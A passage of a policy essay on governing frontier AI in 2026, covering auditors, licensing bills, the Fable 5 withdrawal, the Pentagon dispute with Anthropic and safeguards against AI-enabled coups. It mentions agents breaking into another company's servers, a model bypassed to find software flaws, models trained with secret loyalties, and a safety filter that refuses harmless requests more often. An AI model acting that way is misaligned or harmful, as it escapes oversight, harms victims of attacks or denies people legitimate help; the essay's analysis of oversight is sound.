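The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned in the letter that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement. Balesni believes the company fired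 all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Companies have good reasons for such rules. A leaked security flaw, for example, could help an attacker. To decide whether the dismissals were fair, someone would have to read the policy and the messages, and ask METR what it had been entitled to see. No outside body has published such a review.

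The uncertainty itself is a problem for oversight. OpenAI invited the evaluator, set the rules for talking to it, investigated its own employees and decided the penalty. Even if the penalty was justified, other employees have a reason to be less frank with evaluators.

Existing law may not help that employee much. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some safety staff since January 2026, but only when they report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside their company. Private evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators and let someone outside the company review disputes about what an employee disclosed.

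### Rules and proposals in December 2026

Governments and companies have created several instruments that give outsiders some of these powers. The table compares who would examine a model and who could stop it under each one.

| Instrument | Status | Who examines the company or model | Before release | Who outside the company can delay or stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | In force | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The developer tests; no official approval | The Commission, within the EU |
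| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor hired by the company | No required test | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The US government |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Official approval | The US government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests against government standards, even before internal use | The US government |
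| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No required approval | Nobody |

The EU has the strongest rules now in force. Under them, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and examine the model itself, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

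The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, generally calls for outside evaluators as well. It sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act have had legal protection since August. The main gap is that a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, so the Commission may have to act after millions of people have begun to use it.

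The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The text allows for these steps to become law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

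Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In December, the companies at least agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
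| Create a team of its own to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal rules for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The accord still has some value, because missing a date would embarrass a company that had promised to meet it, and its staff could cite the promise when asking for more time or money.

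The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary AI commitments drawn up by the Biden administration, and researchers later scored them on their public actions. The average score was 17% for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the new accord. A company that scored zero may have taken precautions without disclosing them, but then the public could not tell whether it had kept its word.

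The three congressional proposals would place legal duties on AI developers rather than rely on trust. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the government would license the outside verifiers, with $100 million a year to run the system from 2027 to 2029. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The draft also protected whistleblowers. The version introduced in July required independent audits and incident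 reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before release. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require this of every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

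The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models even before the company's own staff could use them, which addresses the danger that a few executives could secretly use a powerful model before anyone else. The Act would also let the regulator require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast capabilities grow. As a precedent for embedding officials, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant site and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the operator.

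Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline with two Democrats in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September and could veto a bill.

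States have moved faster. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California applies its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. New York has its own law, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

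The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, is the broadest of these agreements and one of the weakest. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A shared alert could still help a company avoid another's mistake.

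Most of these rules address catastrophes, so they could miss harms to judgment and public opinion. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An inspector looking for such risks has no reason to check whether a chatbot favours a political party. The EU's code is a partial exception because it covers large-scale manipulation. Lawmakers could extend an audit at little extra cost by requiring the auditor to read a chatbot's standing instructions and ask it matched political questions. The auditor should publish the results but not enforce changes, since disclosing a slant is safer than letting officials regulate it.

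### Would oversight cost too much?

Opponents of strong oversight argue that it slows useful technology. A model that helps doctors or finds security flaws does no good until it is released, and foreign competitors might not wait for approval. If American developers release a new model every few months, a three-month review could eliminate much of their lead over Chinese developers.

Drug regulation suggests that more funding can speed up reviews. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. The median time to approve a new drug application fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the new review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, so the deadlines may have made some reviewers hurry. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act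 would also let the regulator charge fees. Compulsory fees threaten independence less than payments to an auditor do, because a company can't switch regulators.

Testing during development could save more time, because an evaluator who has followed a model for months doesn't have to start from scratch when the developer wants to release it. Incident reports and whistleblower protection need not delay a release. The objection is therefore mainly an argument against licensing, and it is stronger for a model that is only a small improvement on one already in use.

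### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Oversight can also keep newcomers out, because much of its cost is the same for every company. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies may welcome oversight for this reason.

Privacy law provides evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that shortly after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies, and the market for those companies' services became 17% more concentrated. Google lost less business than its smaller competitors. The effect faded by the end of the year, perhaps because websites expected little enforcement.

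The usual reply is to exempt small developers. California's law and the June draft exempt those with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. An audit also costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a newcomer that can raise $2 billion for computing can probably find $10 million for compliance. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded company might build a very capable model before it sells anything. A threshold based on capability or training computation would miss fewer risky models.

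Waiting for approval can hurt a new AI company more than an established one. The established company can keep selling its previous model during a review, while the new one may be paying for staff and rented chips with no income. If Congress chooses licensing, a guaranteed timetable and priority for first-time applicants would reduce this disadvantage. Strict rules could still entrench a few companies, leaving the overseer with fewer competitors to compare each one with.

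### Do regulators know enough?

The third objection, which Trump made when he presented the accord, is that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He has a point. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its most important requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that don't yet exist. If Congress made such tests compulsory now, companies might pass them even if their models were unsafe.

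Regulators who lack expertise tend to rely on the companies they regulate for it. The US aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the authority. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. An overseer that depends on a company's experts may therefore do little more than approve their conclusions.

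Governments can hire their own experts if they pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced models and reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The June draft in Congress would let the American regulator pay technical staff more than the normal government scale. Private evaluators such as METR have also done useful work with far fewer people than the companies they examine have.

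An overseer doesn't need to know more than an AI company if the company has to prove its case. A judge who couldn't build a bridge can still reject an engineer's evidence about one because it leaves an obvious question unanswered. This works for AI only if the overseer can check the company's argument against its records and what its employees say, because the company could otherwise leave out the evidence that would have raised the question.

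Some critics would rather rely on the courts. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Liability doesn't depend on a regulator predicting which models are dangerous, and the SAFE AI Act would strengthen it. But it applies only after the damage is done, and only if someone can show that they were harmed. A voter who had received slanted answers could hardly show that.

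Governments have reason to introduce these powers in stages because current tests are weak. They can require developers to keep records, report incidents and protect whistleblowers now, since none of these measures depends on a reliable test of a model's safety. The records and incident reports would also help evaluators build better tests. A general licensing system has to wait for those tests, because without them an approval would be poor evidence that a model is safe. Governments need emergency authority to stop a model before then, and some cases are clear enough to act on without a new test, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers.

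## Limits on governments and on the overseers themselves

An authority that can block an AI model can misuse that power. It could delay a product because the company had criticised the president, or approve a chatbot only after the company changed its political answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" seems too strong, since drug and aviation regulators have blocked products for decades, mostly without choosing targets by their politics. But AI models, unlike drugs and planes, answer voters' questions and read their messages, so a government has more to gain from controlling them. Torges also estimates that more than half of the danger of a power grab comes from routes that involve a head of government.

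### The secret framework and the withdrawn models

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause nothing in the order authorises a licensing requirement.

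*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had finished the detailed framework by the start of August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see it. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

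Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know the scheme's legal basis or how the government picks trusted partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which a president secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denies it to the Democrats.

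The government soon acted without the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

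The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the Commerce Department kept its order secret, so outsiders could not properly compare the two accounts.

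The likely legal basis was a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, but never so broadly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the June order.

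A scheme backed by that threat is hard to call voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to launch it more widely. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

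Critics of these events don't all want less regulation. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) faults the June order for not being mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. A public licensing law would at least give a company a written decision and a standard to appeal against, whereas OpenAI had only a request. The withdrawal of Fable 5 may have been reasonable, but a government that wanted to punish a critic could have done the same thing.

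### Surveillance, weapons and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

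The government has a serious argument. An army needs to know that its software will work when it gives a lawful order, and voters did not choose Anthropic's founders to set military policy. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

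Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law. She found in March that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Another ruling in California in the summer also went against the Pentagon.

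Anthropic's best argument, made by its lawyer and reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), is that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. That would have protected the military from software it didn't trust. The supply-risk label went further by barring contractors from using Claude on defence work, and it showed other suppliers that they might be punished for refusing publicly.

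Neither a company nor a defence secretary should decide whether the state may use AI for mass surveillance. Congress could settle this by law, but until it does, a rule allowing "any lawful use" of AI protects people only as well as existing law does. Since 2018, for example, American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. AI makes it much easier to search such data for everyone who attended a protest.

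### Rules for the state's own AI

Many safeguards against a power grab would bind governments as well as companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes that government AI should follow the law and serve no party's interests, and that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Sensitive orders could require approval from several senior officials, and judges could have the power to veto some of them. Governments and developers could write these rules into contracts and train models to follow them.

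Such rules fail if the people bound by them also interpret them. A president's lawyers can usually find an argument that an order is legal, and a model can't hold a hearing to test it. Some dangerous acts may not be illegal yet, such as secretly training a model to favour its maker. Laws on AI tend to leave out the state's most dangerous uses. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

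*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies. Governments reused administrative data to pursue people, and users ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge. Systems run by security or military bodies often escaped formal oversight, and when a system was spread across many organisations, nobody was clearly responsible. The study covered only cases with enough public information, so it can't show how common these problems are. But its findings suggest that rules need an inspector from outside the agency who can read the system's logs.

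### Audits for secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues would give auditors access to a model's inner workings, its training data, its training code, a history of every change to that code, and records of what the developer's own AI did during development.

A developer can make tampering with a finished model easier to detect by taking its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters, and storing copies elsewhere. If anyone alters even one parameter, the new fingerprint won't match the stored copies. Fingerprinting can't detect a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken. To make it harder to train in such a loyalty, a developer can require two people to approve changes to the code and have separate teams write the model's rules, prepare its training data and train it.

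An audit gives little protection against a head of government who can classify the project and keep the auditors out. The auditors should therefore report to the legislature as well as the executive, and no military system should enter service unless they were able to examine it.

### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to build critical systems with AI from several independent developers. Suppose each supplier's AI has a 5% chance of being secretly disloyal, independently of the others. For an army that uses three suppliers:

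chance that at least one is disloyal = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

chance that at least two are disloyal = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

An army with three suppliers is more likely to have a disloyal system somewhere than an army with one. Using three protects the army only if no system can act alone, for example because two have to agree before a drone fires. The 0.7% figure also depends on the suppliers being independent. If all three used the same AI to write their code, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, and the risk could rise back towards 5%.

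This arrangement works better against a disloyal company than against a disloyal government, which can replace a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon did. Legal limits on every supplier would prevent a government from seeking out the most obedient one.

### Shared access to the strongest models

If several groups have the same capable AI, none can easily use it to overpower the others. But wide access to some abilities would also help criminals, so Davidson and colleagues suggest different limits on access to each ability.

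| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning and political strategy | The public where possible; otherwise legislators of all parties, auditors and others |

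An opposition party with access to a strong model could search a long emergency decree for a clause that lets the president postpone an election. The June order gives access to the executive and to partners the executive helps choose, but not to Congress, the courts or the opposition. Congress could require the government to give the leaders of both parties a list of these partners.

Each new user could leak or misuse the model. Legislators could reduce that risk by using it on secure government computers, as they do to read classified documents, but the executive would then have to be blocked from seeing what they asked.

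### Expiry dates and emergency powers

A government may need to stop a dangerous model before a legislature can debate it. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If a restriction has an expiry date, the government must justify it again to extend it, and a mistaken restriction can lapse without anyone having to admit the error.

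Emergency powers often outlast their expiry dates. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over the border with Mexico. A restriction on an AI model should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to extend it. The government also shouldn't be able to renew the restriction by issuing a nearly identical order.

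### Courts and legislatures with their own experts

Court review also has to be fast. Anthropic filed its California case on 9 March and won a first order on 26 March, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Seventeen days is quick for a court, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A company that sued over a similar ban might not win an order until the ban was about to end.

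Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any system for licensing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that it can be banned. A similar rule for AI would put the burden on the government instead of on a company that is losing customers every day.

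Judges without technical knowledge may leave hard questions to the government. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's label, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military buys "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. Courts could appoint their own technical advisers with security clearances. Congress could rebuild something like the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers independent scientific advice until Congress cut its funding in 1995.

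Judges also need to hear from both sides. America's foreign intelligence court, which normally heard only from the government, rejected about a dozen of more than 33,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials changed some applications after judges raised concerns, so counting only rejections makes the court look more lenient than it was. Still, an opposing lawyer might have found more to question. Better advice also doesn't make a legislature willing to act, since a majority from the president's party can ignore the legislature's own experts as easily as the president's.

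### Competition policy

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive deals, or make a dominant company share something its rivals need. In September 2025, a judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine or its Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The government had sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

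Authorities could act sooner on a narrower problem by forbidding a cloud company that also makes AI models from favouring its own models when chips are short. They can do less about a sole supplier such as ASML. More competition may also push developers to release models with less testing, so it can't replace safety rules.

A government can abuse these powers too. In 2025, the US communications regulator approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias in CBS's news. A regulator reviewing an AI company's merger could ask for similar promises about a chatbot's political answers. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons and allowing appeals would make such bargains harder to hide.

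### Can AI be one of the checks?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader division of powers. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and businesses, because these systems already approve loans, screen job applicants and sort information with little human involvement. They don't claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. They track five kinds of power across the four actors: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative (over the stories people use to interpret events), authoritative and physical. They want each actor to check the others, with authority spread across many institutions, as in a federal constitution.

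This is a useful way to look at the withdrawal of Fable 5. The state used its authority against a business, which could do little except comply and negotiate. The people who relied on the model had no say. Assessing only the model's hacking ability would have missed this imbalance.

The idea of AI as an independent check is less convincing. A developer can retrain its model in a way that a president can't retrain the Supreme Court, and a government may be able to force the developer to do it. If Claude refuses an order, the check comes from Anthropic. An AI that nobody could retrain would be more independent, but nobody could correct it when it was wrong. Treating AI as an actor could also help a company blame its product for harm the company caused.

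A more modest version could work. Legislators could list a few orders that every model must refuse, such as an order to help cancel an election, and auditors could test whether models refuse them. The legislature and auditors would then provide the check, using AI to carry it out.

### Giving the public a say

Legislators and auditors, like the companies Leo XIV criticized for choosing an AI's values, are a small group deciding for everyone else. Several trials have instead asked the public what rules an AI should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one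 principle from the project, on disability rights, to Claude's rules.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that people with little internet access were hard to reach. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. It changed some of its rules in response and rejected other suggestions. These trials suggest that ordinary people can produce workable rules, but both companies kept the final say.

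A citizens' assembly can have more authority. Organisers choose members by lottery, which makes them hard to lobby in advance, and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would need a route to a binding decision, such as a referendum or a guaranteed vote in parliament. Its organisers would choose the experts, so they would need to be independent of the government and the industry.

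Workers can bargain over how employers use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI and must tell writers when material they give them was made with it. In Germany, elected works councils have to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. But in 2024, a Hamburg court let an employer allow ChatGPT without its council's consent, because staff used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and gradual disempowerment would reduce that need.

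Communities have some influence too. The American votes against data centres in November show that residents can block a building, though they can't decide how models running elsewhere behave. Amsterdam consulted a council that included benefit recipients about Smart Check, a tool for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The council opposed it but had no veto, and the city ran a pilot anyway. The pilot showed bias, and the city abandoned the tool in 2023.

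Another proposal is to treat data as a shared good. One person's messages or medical scans are worth almost nothing to an AI developer, so that person has no bargaining power, but a large group can set terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech from its community in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It still controls the recordings and lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori. Collective control works best for data that nobody else has. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a group can't take back what a model has learned from it.

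### Checks from outside the country

A government that controls its own courts and regulators may still answer to other governments. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

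Neither proposal will do much to restrain governments if it leaves out their security services and armies. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is binding and covers the public sector, but countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Inspection would also be difficult. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work because they mainly checked sites that Iraq had declared. A copy of an AI model is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. Countries could agree on incident reporting sooner, because they can warn one another about a flaw in a company's model without letting foreign inspectors into their military systems.
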